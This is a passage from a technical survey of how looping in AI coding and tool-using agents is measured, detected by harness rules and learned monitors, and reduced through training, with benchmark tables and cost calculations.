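A more direct test is to reduce the loops and see whether success improves. DeLoop does this by training the agent on preference pairs from its own runs. Each pair contains a step the agent repeated and the different action it later took.

The search for online servers on a grid, described earlier, produced this one:

- **History:** everything before the repeated search, including an earlier search that returned row 3, column 0.
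- **Rejected action:** `FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(start_row=3, start_col=0)`, which returns the same server again.
- **Chosen action:** `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`, which the agent tried later in the run and which lets the search move on.

In each pair, the chosen action is the first later step that is neither a repeat nor the same call as the rejected action. Selecting it doesn't require judging whether the action was a good idea or whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

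The training method is direct preference optimisation. Write *x* for the history, *y*⁺ for the chosen action and *y*⁻ for the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original. The method minimises

loss = −log σ(β*z*), where *z* = log[π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − log[π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)].

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β was 0.05. At the start, the two models are identical, so *z* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

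It can do so even if the chosen action becomes no more likely. During training, the average log-probability of the chosen actions fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the rejected actions fell much further, from −40.6 to −132.6, so the model mostly learned which actions to avoid. These changes give *z* = −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9, and a pair with these values has a loss of about 0.01.

Its behaviour fits this. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the trained model repeated itself 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6% before training. It chose the recorded recovery about as often as before, roughly one time in five, but ended the task with an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

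The results with summaries, before and after training, were:

| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 19.2 → 15.0 | 49.7% → 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

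Loops and steps fell for every model, but success barely changed for the two smallest. If loops caused the whole 17-point difference in failure rate between Qwen3-8B's looping and loop-free runs, then by a rough calculation, removing loops from 51% of its runs should have raised success by about 9 points. The actual gain was 0.8. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B predicts a gain of 7 points, and the actual gain was 7.2. Loops may matter more when the model can solve the task once it stops looping, but training also affected when the models stopped, so the close match for Qwen3-14B could be a coincidence.

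On 164 tasks that the trained Qwen3-8B typically answered within four steps, it solved 30.1% of runs, the same share as before training, but took 2.7 steps instead of 13.0.

Adding pairs from other environments raised Qwen3-8B's CodeGym success to 30.3%, with loops in 10.1% of runs. In AppWorld, this version looped much less but solved 5.8% of tasks, down from 7.0%. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, was the closest test to ordinary coding. There, the version trained only on CodeGym made 6.9 unproductive duplicate calls per task, down from 16.6.

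### Refusing repeated calls

A simpler remedy is a blocker in the harness that refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the old result with a warning. Chen and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-8B:

| Setup | Tasks where the agent proposed a repeat | Runs that executed a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69.8% | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
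| Training | 13.6% | 6.1% | 4.7 | 25.9% |
| Both | 13.7% | 1.3% | 4.8 | 27.7% |

The blocker and the training look equally good if we count only executed loops. But with the blocker, the agent kept asking for the same things, and each refused request still used up a turn and the tokens to write it. (The study also gives the blocker a loop rate of 46.7%, which includes refused calls.)

Such a blocker would be risky in a coding agent because it could stop the agent from rerunning tests after an edit. Ledger avoids this by tracking changes to the code. It withholds a repeated read or search only if the old result is still valid and visible to the model. If the agent reruns a test without having edited anything, Ledger lets the test run and adds a note. These rules alone raised MiniMax M2.5's success rate from 75.8% to 80.4%, though model calls fell by only about 3%.

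### From repeated calls to alternating goals

Losing history probably also contributes to goal alternation. A record of past calls may not prevent it, because the record shows that the agent added a check for slashes but not why.

Something similar happened in Claude Code in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude continued with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude also undid its own fixes.

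In DeLoop, Chen and colleagues counted cases where the agent changed a call's arguments from A to B and back to A within three calls. These made up 0.4% of actions when the agent had the full history and 0.3% when it had summaries. However, CodeGym doesn't put working code in conflict with safe code, so we can infer little from these low rates about how often that conflict leads to alternation.

When an agent alternates between goals, the rule for repeats misses edits that the agent words differently, but it might still catch the test runs. In the file-download example, the test command stays the same, and the same test fails after revisions 1 and 3. The rule would flag the second failure only if the two outputs matched exactly, and test reports often include details that can differ between runs, such as running times or the line of code that failed.

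A match would cause a different problem, because the flagged step would be the test run rather than the edit that brought back the old failure. DeLoop would then use running the tests as its rejected action and train the agent to skip the step that reveals the conflict.

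## Detecting loops with rules

A monitor is a rule or model that checks a run for problems and flags them. Rules compare text and count matches, so they need no extra model calls, and a developer can work out why one raised an alarm. Most rules in published agents detect repeated tool calls, which is enough to catch plain repetition. An agent that alternates between safe code and working code may never repeat an edit exactly, so detecting that loop requires more detailed records.

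### What to record after each step

| Record | In the download example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call, normalised | Run `pytest` in the project folder | Identical or alternating calls |
| The result, normalised | One test failed, one passed | Repeated errors and calls that return nothing new |
| A hash of the code | A short string such as `9f3c21` | A return to an earlier version |
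| Code elements added, removed or changed | `download` changed | Code that the agent deletes and later restores |
| The result of each test | Functional test passes, security test fails | One goal traded for another |

Normalising a record removes differences that don't matter, such as differences in running time or in the order of the fields in a request. A hash is a short string computed from a longer text. Identical versions of the code always have the same hash, and different versions almost never do.

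The harness needs the calls and results after every step, but the other records only after an edit. It should run the tests itself after each edit, because the agent may not. It should also store each test's result separately, in case the agent alternates between two security rules, as may have happened in the Terraform study.

How much to normalise depends on the tool. *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a detector in the software kit from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models. By default, the detector treats two calls as the same only if all their inputs match. Developers can loosen this for each tool. For web searches, they can make it ignore capitalisation and spaces at either end, so that "Cats" and " cats " count as the same search. For shell commands, they can make it compare only the command and the folder.

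### Identical calls

The simplest rule counts how often the agent makes the same call. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has such a rule on by default. Version 1 of the coding agent OpenCode has one too, according to its *Permissions* page. OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, recently changed its rules, which are now much simpler than those in the July 2026 edition of its *Tool-loop detection*.

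| Detector | What must match | Does a different call in between reset the count? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Call, written reasoning and result | Yes | Stuck at 4 |
| OpenCode, version 1 | Call | Not stated | Asks the user at 3 |
| OpenClaw, current version | Call | Yes | Adds a note at 3, ends the turn at 20 |
| OpenRouter | Call | No | Reports at 2, refuses the call at 3, ends the run at 6 |

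These differences matter for an agent that alternates between editing and testing. With OpenClaw, every edit resets the count, so the repeated test runs never trigger anything. *Loop guard.rs*, a source file from another open-source agent, takes the same approach, with a limit of five identical calls in a row. According to a comment in the file, a normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never reaches that limit.

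OpenRouter keeps counting identical calls to a tool even when the agent makes other calls in between, so it catches an agent that mixes a useless search with other work. Only a change in the tool's inputs resets the streak. Five identical calls in one turn count as one, because the model has not yet seen a result that should have stopped it. However, the rule doesn't check whether the result has changed, so it has the risk noted earlier for blockers of repeated calls. If an agent has a separate tool for running the tests, the default settings would block its third test run, at around revision 2 of the download example. A developer can avoid this by exempting the test tool. Adding the hash of the code to what must match should also work, since only test runs on unchanged code would then count as repeats.

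The detector is off by default in OpenRouter's kit. OpenCode treats a suspected loop as a permission request, but its automatic mode approves every request that the user's settings don't explicitly deny. By default, the check therefore doesn't stop loops in unattended runs, where they can go on longest. Version 2 of OpenCode no longer includes the loop check among its permissions.

### Two calls in alternation

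An agent can also alternate between two calls without making progress. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, documentation for a Python agent toolkit, gives the example of an agent that keeps searching for "TODO" and then reading the same file. The toolkit's rule detects the loop on the fourth call, when the pair has occurred twice.

It is less clear when OpenHands' rule fires. The documentation sets the threshold at "6+ cycles" of two alternating steps, which would be at least 12 steps. A copy of the project's 2025 code checks only the latest six steps, or three cycles. Steps 1, 3 and 5 must match each other, and so must steps 2, 4 and 6.

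The newer version may have a different rule, because at least one other comparison has changed. In the 2025 code, OpenHands treated two results of a shell command as equal if the command and its exit code (a number that shows whether the command succeeded) matched, whatever the output. According to the current documentation, the detector compares the content of the results. A developer who depends on the threshold can test it with an agent that alternates on purpose. OpenHands supplies a similar test for identical calls, in which the agent lists a folder's contents five times.

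None of these alternation rules would catch the download loop, even if the agent repeated its edits word for word. One full cycle has four steps:

1. Add the check.
2. Run the tests.
3. Remove the check.
4. Run the tests.

The rules require every second step to match. The test commands match, but the edits between them alternately add and remove the check. A rule that compares the last four steps with the four before them would catch exact copies of this cycle, but not reworded ones. Comparing the agent's written reasoning, as OpenHands does, makes a match even less likely, because the agent can explain the same edit differently each time.

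The July version of OpenClaw's page described a detector for alternating calls that warned at 10 repeats and blocked at 20. It was off by default, and according to the page, the strongest models rarely needed it. By late November the developers had retired it, along with a check that compared results.

### Repeated errors

OpenHands flags an agent after it repeats the same action three times and gets an error each time. The threshold is four when the action succeeds with identical results, presumably because repeating a failed call is less likely to be useful. OpenClaw makes a useful exception for tools that don't exist, counting calls by the tool's name alone so that an agent can't avoid the limit by changing the inputs.

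Failed edits deserve similar treatment. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, studied 4,000 runs in which SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four different models, tried to fix the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Their method, Graphectory, turns a run into a graph. Each distinct action is a point, and arrows connect the actions in the order in which the agent took them. When the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to a point that already exists. The number of such returns is the loop count:

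loop count = number of actions taken − number of distinct actions.

One successful run had 15 actions, 13 of them distinct, so its loop count was 2. The agent repeated a failed edit and then reopened a file.

The researchers define an unresolved retry as several consecutive failed edits to one file with no later success. In one run, SWE-agent with the small model Devstral tried 183 times to replace text in `utils.py` and reached its cost limit without succeeding once.

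Any of the rules in the table would have detected the loop if all 183 calls had been identical, but they could all have missed it if the agent changed the text a little each time. Counting failures by file and type of error is safer. The editing tool can usually identify why a replacement failed: the old text isn't in the file, occurs in several places, or is the same as the new text. A monitor can't use the outcome of later edits during the run, so a live version of the rule needs a fixed limit, such as five consecutive failures on one file.

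### A return to earlier code

Comparing hashes of the code can detect a return to an earlier version that comparing the agent's calls would miss. If revision 2 in the download example only deletes the check that revision 1 added, the code is identical to the draft and has the same hash. Liu and colleagues call such a return an edit reversion. A single reversion is often sensible, since the agent may have tried an idea and found that it didn't work. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 changed a file at step 14, ran into test failures at steps 15 and 16, and restored the original at step 17. They found more reversions in unsuccessful runs, but some in successful runs too.

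To separate a useful return from a loop, *TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, checks what happens next. A cycle begins and ends in the same state, with no other state repeated on the way. A loop is a cycle that copies the one immediately before it, action for action. The first cycle doesn't count as a loop because the agent could still use it to try a new path. The loop ratio is then

LR = Σ (*j* − *i*) / *N*,

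where the sum covers every loop, *i* and *j* are the steps at which a loop starts and ends, and *N* is the total number of actions.

For a coding agent, the hash could serve as the state and each revision as one action. If the agent alternates between exactly two versions, the first cycle ends at revision 2, and revisions 3 and 4 form the first loop. With cycles counted end to end, the ratio is 50% (2/4) after four revisions and 80% (8/10) after ten. If the agent words its check differently each time, the ratio is zero, because no cycle exactly repeats the one before.

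*TIDE* measured the ratio in five settings, including Sudoku, a simulated shop and a grid with dangerous squares, but none involved coding. Larger models usually looped less. In the shop, loops made up 36.7% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions and 5.7% of the 30-billion-parameter version's. On the grid, the larger model looped slightly more, at 37.7% against 32.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five settings. These tasks are much simpler than most coding work, but the figures support OpenClaw's advice that the best models rarely get stuck in exact loops. Rules for detecting exact loops will therefore find few in such models' runs.

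### Code that the agent deletes and restores

The hash of a whole program won't match an earlier one if the agent restores one function but changes other code. *Your Wish Is My Commit*, the source of the measure of restored code described earlier, instead tracks named elements such as classes and functions. The researchers asked Codex and Claude Code, using five models between them, to keep refactoring programs that were already clean. The sessions lasted ten turns each, for a total of 3,000 turns.

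Write *N*ₜ for the set of elements in the code after turn *t*, and *N*₀ for the original set. The expression *A* \ *B* means everything in *A* that is not in *B*. The removal count is

removals = Σₜ |(*N*ₜ₋₁ \ *N*ₜ) \ *N*₀|.

It counts elements that the agent added itself and later deleted. The reimplementation count is the number of elements *n* for which there are three turns *i* < *j* < *k* such that

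*n* ∈ *N*ᵢ, *n* ∉ *N*ⱼ and *n* ∈ *N*ₖ.

On 50 small algorithm programs, the average number of removals per program ranged from 1.5 for GPT-5.5 to 13.0 for GPT-5.4. Reimplementations were much rarer, with the highest average being 1.32 per program, for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Opus 4.8 removed 3.72 of its own elements per program but restored only 0.02, or one element across all 50 programs. An alarm for any removal would therefore go off in most sessions, while an alarm for restored code would go off rarely for some models and often for others. These agents had no conflicting goals, so the counts show how often agents remove and restore elements in ordinary rewriting and are weak evidence about goal alternation.

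A related measure, region recurrence, tracks whether the agent keeps returning to the same places. Let *C*ₜ be the elements that the agent added, deleted or edited in turn *t*, and let *H*ₜ₋₁ be all those it had changed before. The share of revisited elements in turn *t* is

ρₜ = |*C*ₜ ∩ *H*ₜ₋₁| / |*C*ₜ|,

and the measure is the average of ρₜ from turn 2 onwards. It was 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the algorithm programs and between 22.9% and 25.5% for the three GPT models.

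In the download example, the check is a couple of lines inside `download`. The tool doesn't track individual lines, so its counts of removals and reimplementations stay at zero. Recurrence is 100%, the maximum, because every revision changes the same function, but it would be just as high for an agent that was steadily improving that function. Telling a looping agent from an improving one requires the test results.

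### Outcome pairs that flip without a new best

The most direct sign of goal alternation is that the agent keeps switching which goal it satisfies without getting closer to satisfying both. The following algorithm takes as input the share of functional tests and the share of security tests passed after each revision.

```python
best, favoured, switches = -1, None, 0

def check(functional, security):
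    global best, favoured, switches
    score = min(functional, security)
    if score > best:
        best, switches = score, 0
    if (functional == 1) != (security == 1):  # one goal met
        now = "function" if functional == 1 else "security"
        if favoured and now != favoured:
            switches += 1
        favoured = now
    return switches >= 3
```

The score is the result for the goal that is doing worse, so it can't rise if the agent improves one goal by giving up the other. A new best score resets the count of switches, so progress counts even when the outcome pair stays the same. The algorithm doesn't count revisions that fail both goals as switches, since an agent may produce a broken version while moving from one goal to the other.

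Suppose the agent has a budget of ten revisions and words every edit differently:

| Version | How the code handles the name | Outcome pair | Switches | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Opens `"/srv/files/" + name` | pass/fail | 0 | No |
| Revision 1 | Adds `if "/" in name: raise ValueError(name)` | fail/pass | 1 | No |
| Revision 2 | Deletes the check and opens `os.path.join("/srv/files", name)` | pass/fail | 2 | No |
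| Revision 3 | Adds `if os.path.dirname(name): raise PermissionError(name)` | fail/pass | 3 | **Yes** |

The score is zero throughout, because each version fails one goal completely. The alarm goes off after revision 3, with seven revisions left.

Exact matching finds nothing by then, because no edit occurs twice and all four versions have different hashes. The test command repeats, but its raw output includes a running time that varies. If the harness removes the time, the test report after revision 2 may match the one after the draft. A rule that requires three matching reports would fire at revision 4 at the earliest, assuming the agent returns to the same failure.

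Three switches between goals is a reasonable initial threshold for the alarm. At the first switch, the agent discovers that its fix for one goal harms the other. The second switch reverses the first. The third repeats a trade-off the agent has already made, so it probably adds no new information. The alarm can't show whether the two goals contradict each other.

Some runs get stuck without switching back. In Cheng's second study of course websites, ChatGPT-5 made the whole PHP site secure but never got it working again. That run had one switch, so the algorithm would have raised no alarm. A second counter can detect such stagnation by tracking the number of revisions since the best score last rose.

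### False alarms

A false alarm flags a run that would have succeeded if left alone. Polling is an obvious cause, because an agent waiting for a build to finish has to check its status repeatedly. OpenClaw exempts tools that wait, read a running program's log or take screenshots, and OpenRouter lets developers exempt any tool. Without an exemption, comparing the content of results helps. The 2025 version of OpenHands could have flagged an agent for reading the end of a growing log four times in a row, even though the log changed each time, because the command and exit code stayed the same.

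Rules can also wrongly flag legitimate test runs. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample of their runs by hand, they found that none of the patterns their rules had flagged during testing was inefficient. A call should therefore not count as a repeat if the code has changed since the previous call. The small coding agent atomcode blocks a repeated call only if the earlier calls gave the same output and nothing relevant changed in between.

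Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, are harder to handle. A flaky functional test can't trigger the outcome alarm by itself, because a switch also requires the security result to change. But it can delay the alarm if an accidental failure hides a switch or an accidental pass looks like a new best score. If two test runs with the same code hash give different results, the test is unreliable or something outside the code has changed. The harness can rerun such a test a few times before it records the outcome.

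Batch work can also resemble a loop. An agent that makes the same small correction in 40 files takes 40 similar steps, all of them necessary. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, uses a model to look for loops in long runs. A proposed change added instructions for the model to treat such batches as legitimate and to compare file paths, line numbers and content. The change also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthened the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10.

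### What the rules miss

Outcome pairs reflect only what the tests check. Suppose the agent now rejects names that contain two dots. `download` returns `reports/june.pdf` and refuses `../config`, so the pair is pass/pass. But in Python, joining `/srv/files` to a name that begins with a slash discards the folder, so a request for `/etc/passwd` returns a system file. This raises no alarm because both tests pass and the task appears finished. The outcome pair also stays the same if the agent breaks and restores a feature that has no test.

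Longer cycles can involve more than two goals. If there is also a test for speed, the agent might secure the function with a slow check, speed it up by dropping support for subfolders, and then restore that support by removing the check. The algorithm above tracks only two goals and would detect this cycle late, if at all. A more general version records which tests pass after each revision and raises an alarm when the same change from one set of passing tests to another recurs without a new best score.

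If the results cycle through *m* different sets, the first repeated change comes at revision *m* + 1. That is revision 3 for two sets, as in the download example, and revision 4 for three. Longer cycles therefore use more of the budget before any rule of this kind can detect them.

Rules based on calls also miss some loops. OpenRouter warns that a loop can go undetected if the model puts a new timestamp or random value into each request, and that the text check doesn't recognise the same idea in different words. Tighter normalisation solves the timestamp problem, but deciding whether two differently worded edits do the same thing generally requires running them.

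### Choosing thresholds

The right threshold depends first on what the alarm triggers. OpenClaw and OpenRouter use a low threshold for a mild response and a higher one for ending the run. This makes sense because a mistaken note to the agent uses only a few tokens, while a mistaken stop throws away a run that would have succeeded.

The usefulness of a fixed threshold also depends on the agent's budget. OpenClaw ends a turn at the 20th identical call. Twenty calls would have used 13% of the budget in the 150-step runs by Gandhi and colleagues. Under the limit of 25 tool calls mentioned on Cursor's forum, they would have used 80%, and the rule would have triggered too late to be of much use.

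Low thresholds can also interrupt slow progress. In Cheng's study, the assignments and uploads part of the PHP website passed 50% of its functional tests for three rounds, then 100% in the fourth. A rule that ended the run after two revisions without a new best would have stopped it one round before it succeeded, while a limit of three would have let it finish.

Developers can test thresholds on saved runs without paying for new ones. They replay each log through the rule, count how many successful runs it flags at each setting, and check how much of the budget was left when it flagged the failed runs. The rule always produces the same result for the same log, so the test is quick to repeat for a new model. Repeating the test is worthwhile because the reimplementation counts above differed more than sixtyfold between models.

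A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a warning. For that, Liu and colleagues added live rules to SWE-agent. Their monitor looked for repeated cycles of actions, departures from the planned order of work, and long periods in one phase, such as five steps of browsing files without an edit. They tested it on 86 tasks where these problems had persisted when they repeated the runs:

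| Model | Tasks | Solved without the monitor | Solved with it | Average steps without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 |

In total, the models solved about 19 tasks with the monitor, instead of 9 without it. This comparison favours the monitor, because without it a task counted as solved only if every repeated run solved it. The share of runs with repeated cycles also fell from 100% to less than 10% for each model, but part of that drop may be because the monitor deleted from the agent's history any step that completed a cycle. The shorter runs are more convincing evidence, especially for Devstral-Small, which used 60% fewer steps and still solved slightly more tasks.

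## Predicting failure before the budget is spent

Rules like these fire only after the agent has repeated a step or switched goals several times. In the download example, that took three of the ten revisions. Researchers have therefore built monitors that look for earlier signs of trouble. Some estimate whether a loop is coming, and others whether the run will fail for any reason.

### Falling entropy before a loop

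A language model gives every possible next token a probability before one of them is picked. These probabilities show how open the agent's next action still is, and entropy turns that openness into a number:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum covers every possible action and *p* is the action's probability. If an agent is equally likely to read a file, search, edit or run the tests, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives 97% to running the tests and 1% to each of the others, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

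Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied command-line agents in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*. In runs that ended in a loop, the entropy of the agent's actions drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began, as the agent became steadily more confident and predictable. Once in a loop, agents rarely got out. Chen and colleagues' repeat rule can't flag anything until the second identical call.

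The researchers turn the drift into a warning by using the Mann–Whitney U test to compare recent entropy values with values from loop-free runs. The test compares every recent value with every loop-free value and counts how often the recent one is lower. For example, if the recent values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the loop-free values are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, the recent value is lower in eight of the nine pairs. About half would be expected if the groups did not differ. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a count of eight or nine one time in ten, so a real monitor needs a longer window.

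Duan and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random. If it acted directly on the actions in the 97% example, doubling it from 1 to 2 would cut the favourite's share to 77% and raise the entropy to about 1.15 bits. The other was to summarise the agent's history. Both lowered the share of runs with a loop:

| Model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summarisation |
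|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Most of the loops remained. The researchers still favour summarisation because it did less harm to the accuracy of strong models. This is surprising because in DeLoop, summaries roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's loop rate. Timing might explain the difference, though neither study tested this. DeLoop's summaries also interrupted healthy runs, whereas a summary that follows a warning interrupts a run that has already become predictable.

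Temperature has a similar effect in agents built on diffusion language models. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counted these agents' retries, including both a single repeated action and two alternating actions. Lower temperatures produced more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons. But in a simulated household, one setup retried less than the standard agent and also completed fewer tasks. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers a possible reason from a synthetic reasoning task. A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but the step that would make progress still has too low a probability, so the model spends longer on other steps before finding it.

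### Low confidence as a sign of failure

The entropy method needs the model's token probabilities, which not all software provides. For *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to save energy on laptops. They had to switch from Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, to Llama.cpp because Ollama did not expose the probabilities.

AgentStop uses a set of small decision trees to predict whether a run will fail, based on each step's ten lowest token probabilities, output length and overlap with the previous step. The researchers tested it with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which solved 18.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. During the first ten steps, AgentStop's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one) was between 0.6 and 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Stopping runs at step 5 could have cut wasted energy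 by up to 18–19%, counting the energy spent on wrongly stopped runs as waste, while losing fewer than 5% of the successes.

The two monitors rely on opposite signals. Duan and colleagues found that agents became overconfident before they looped, whereas failing runs in AgentStop's data showed lower confidence, measured by token probabilities, in the first ten steps. The measures and agents differed, but a monitor tuned to catch one problem could easily miss the other.

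### How StopLoss learns to predict failure

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that needs only the text of a run, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. They trained it on data from 4,867 programming tasks that GPT models had already attempted.

If the final patch failed the benchmark's tests, every excerpt from that run is labeled ABORT. In successful runs, excerpts that end at either of the last two steps are labeled DELIVER, and earlier ones are labeled CONTINUE. Nobody has to judge individual steps, but the labels are crude because a sensible early step counts as ABORT if the agent ruined its work much later.

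At each check, the monitor receives the step count so far and, for each of the last three steps, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. The researchers shorten long entries and leave out the task description. The first check comes after step 5, and later checks follow every three steps.

**Failure score.** The monitor is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It doesn't write an answer. The software reads the raw scores *z* that the model gives to the first token of each label, and calculates

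*s* = exp(*z*_ABORT) / [exp(*z*_ABORT) + exp(*z*_CONTINUE) + exp(*z*_DELIVER)].

If the three raw scores are 3, 1 and 0, then *s* is 0.84. The main version averages *s* over five separately trained copies of the model.

**Calibration.** A single high score ends a run, so the researchers based the threshold on the highest score each successful run reached at any check. They used 90 successful runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and wanted to stop at most 5% of them, which allows four. They therefore set the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores. At the resulting threshold of 0.876, the run in the example above would continue.

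In one correct stop, the agent was still investigating nested symbolic sums at step 17 when its score reached 0.894. Stopping saved $0.225 of the full run's $0.306 cost. In one false alarm, an agent at step 20 was repeatedly trying to recover its terminal, which was echoing back its keystrokes. Its score was 0.955, but the full run passed.

### StopLoss against model judges

Liang and colleagues compared StopLoss with six general-purpose models acting as judges. Each judge read the same three-step windows and estimated the probability that the run would fail. The agents were Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks.

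The study's main measure is the cost per retained solve:

cost per retained solve = (cost of running the agent + cost of monitoring) / number of successful runs that the monitor left alone.

The table shows StopLoss and the judge with the best AUC in each setting. This AUC compares only excerpts from runs that had spent similar amounts, because failing runs tend to be longer and an ordinary AUC would reward a monitor for detecting run length.

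| Tasks and agent | Monitor | AUC | Cost per retained solve | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | StopLoss | 0.622 | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | +116.8% | 91.8% | 20.2% |
| Verified, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.561 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Verified, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | +34.7% | 95.7% | 32.3% |
| Pro, Luna | StopLoss | 0.614 | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
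| Pro, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.657 | +59.3% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.579 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| Pro, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | −26.5% | 95.3% | 31.1% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, but using it on Verified raised the cost per solve by a third. Its stops avoided 16.0% of the cost of running Sonnet, while its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs themselves. The mismatch was even worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose checks on Luna's 425 Verified runs cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 cost of the runs. Monitoring the same runs with StopLoss cost $0.44.

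StopLoss had a lower cost per retained solve than every judge in all four settings, but it wasn't useful in all of them. With Sonnet on Verified, it never stopped a run, and with Luna on Verified, it caught about six of 119 failures. An analysis of a slightly larger set of the Luna runs found eight correct stops. Three of them accounted for two thirds of the savings, so the 4.5% depends on very few runs.

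On Pro with Luna, StopLoss lost 40 of 144 successes, although the researchers had calibrated it to lose at most 5%. They mention two causes. Most of the increase probably comes from healthy runs receiving higher scores on Pro. The other cause is that longer runs get more checks, each of which can raise a false alarm, but Luna's successful runs had a median of 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which adds only one check. A version based on Qwen3-8B did better in this setting, keeping 84.0% of successes with a 25.7% saving.

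The judges might have done better with the task description or the whole history, although reading more would also have cost more.

### When a monitor pays for itself

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, so each solved task costs $1.67. A monitor then stops some of the runs early:

| Monitor | Running costs avoided | Monitoring cost | Successes lost | Cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
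| None | – | – | – | $100 / 60 = $1.67 |
| Cheap | $10 | $2 | 3 | $92 / 57 = $1.61 |
| Expensive | $10 | $12 | 3 | $102 / 57 = $1.79 |
| Cheap, with more false alarms | $10 | $2 | 6 | $92 / 54 = $1.70 |

Only the first monitor pays for itself. In general, let *g* be the share of running costs that the monitor avoids, *m* its own cost as a share of the original running costs, and *r* the share of successes it stops. The cost per solve changes by a factor of

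(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

which is below 1 exactly when *g* > *m* + *r*. For the cheap monitor, 10% is more than 2% + 5%. For the expensive one, 10% is less than 12% + 5%. For the one with more false alarms, it is less than 2% + 10%.

The formula also shows what a monitor's user gives up. The cheap monitor saves $8 in total but loses three solved tasks, so it is worth using only if a solved task is worth less than about $2.67 to the user. The published figures imply that StopLoss on Pro with Luna cut total spending by about 45%, or roughly $11, but lost 40 solves. Few developers would give up a working patch to save less than 30 cents. With Sonnet on Pro, many users would sensibly prefer Claude Opus 5 to StopLoss, because it kept more of the successes while saving only slightly less per solve.

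The savings also depend on prices. If monitoring had cost about 3.8 times as much, the saving on Verified with Luna would have disappeared. The study priced cached input at the full rate, but providers usually discount these parts of a prompt, which they have already processed. Agents resend their history at every step, so their real running costs may be lower, which would leave less to save.

The calculation assumes that the harness ends the runs it flags. Intervening in a run and letting it continue has other risks. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that a critic with an AUC of 0.94 lowered one model's success rate at question answering by about 26 percentage points.

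### Recognising hard tasks instead of bad runs

A monitor may reach an AUC above 0.5 just by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, without detecting that a run is going wrong.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two tasks from the web framework Django. One agent attempted each task ten times and solved the first nine times and the second once. Imagine a predictor that never looks at a run and gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. There were ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

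- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor is right.
- In one pair it is the other way round, so the predictor is wrong.
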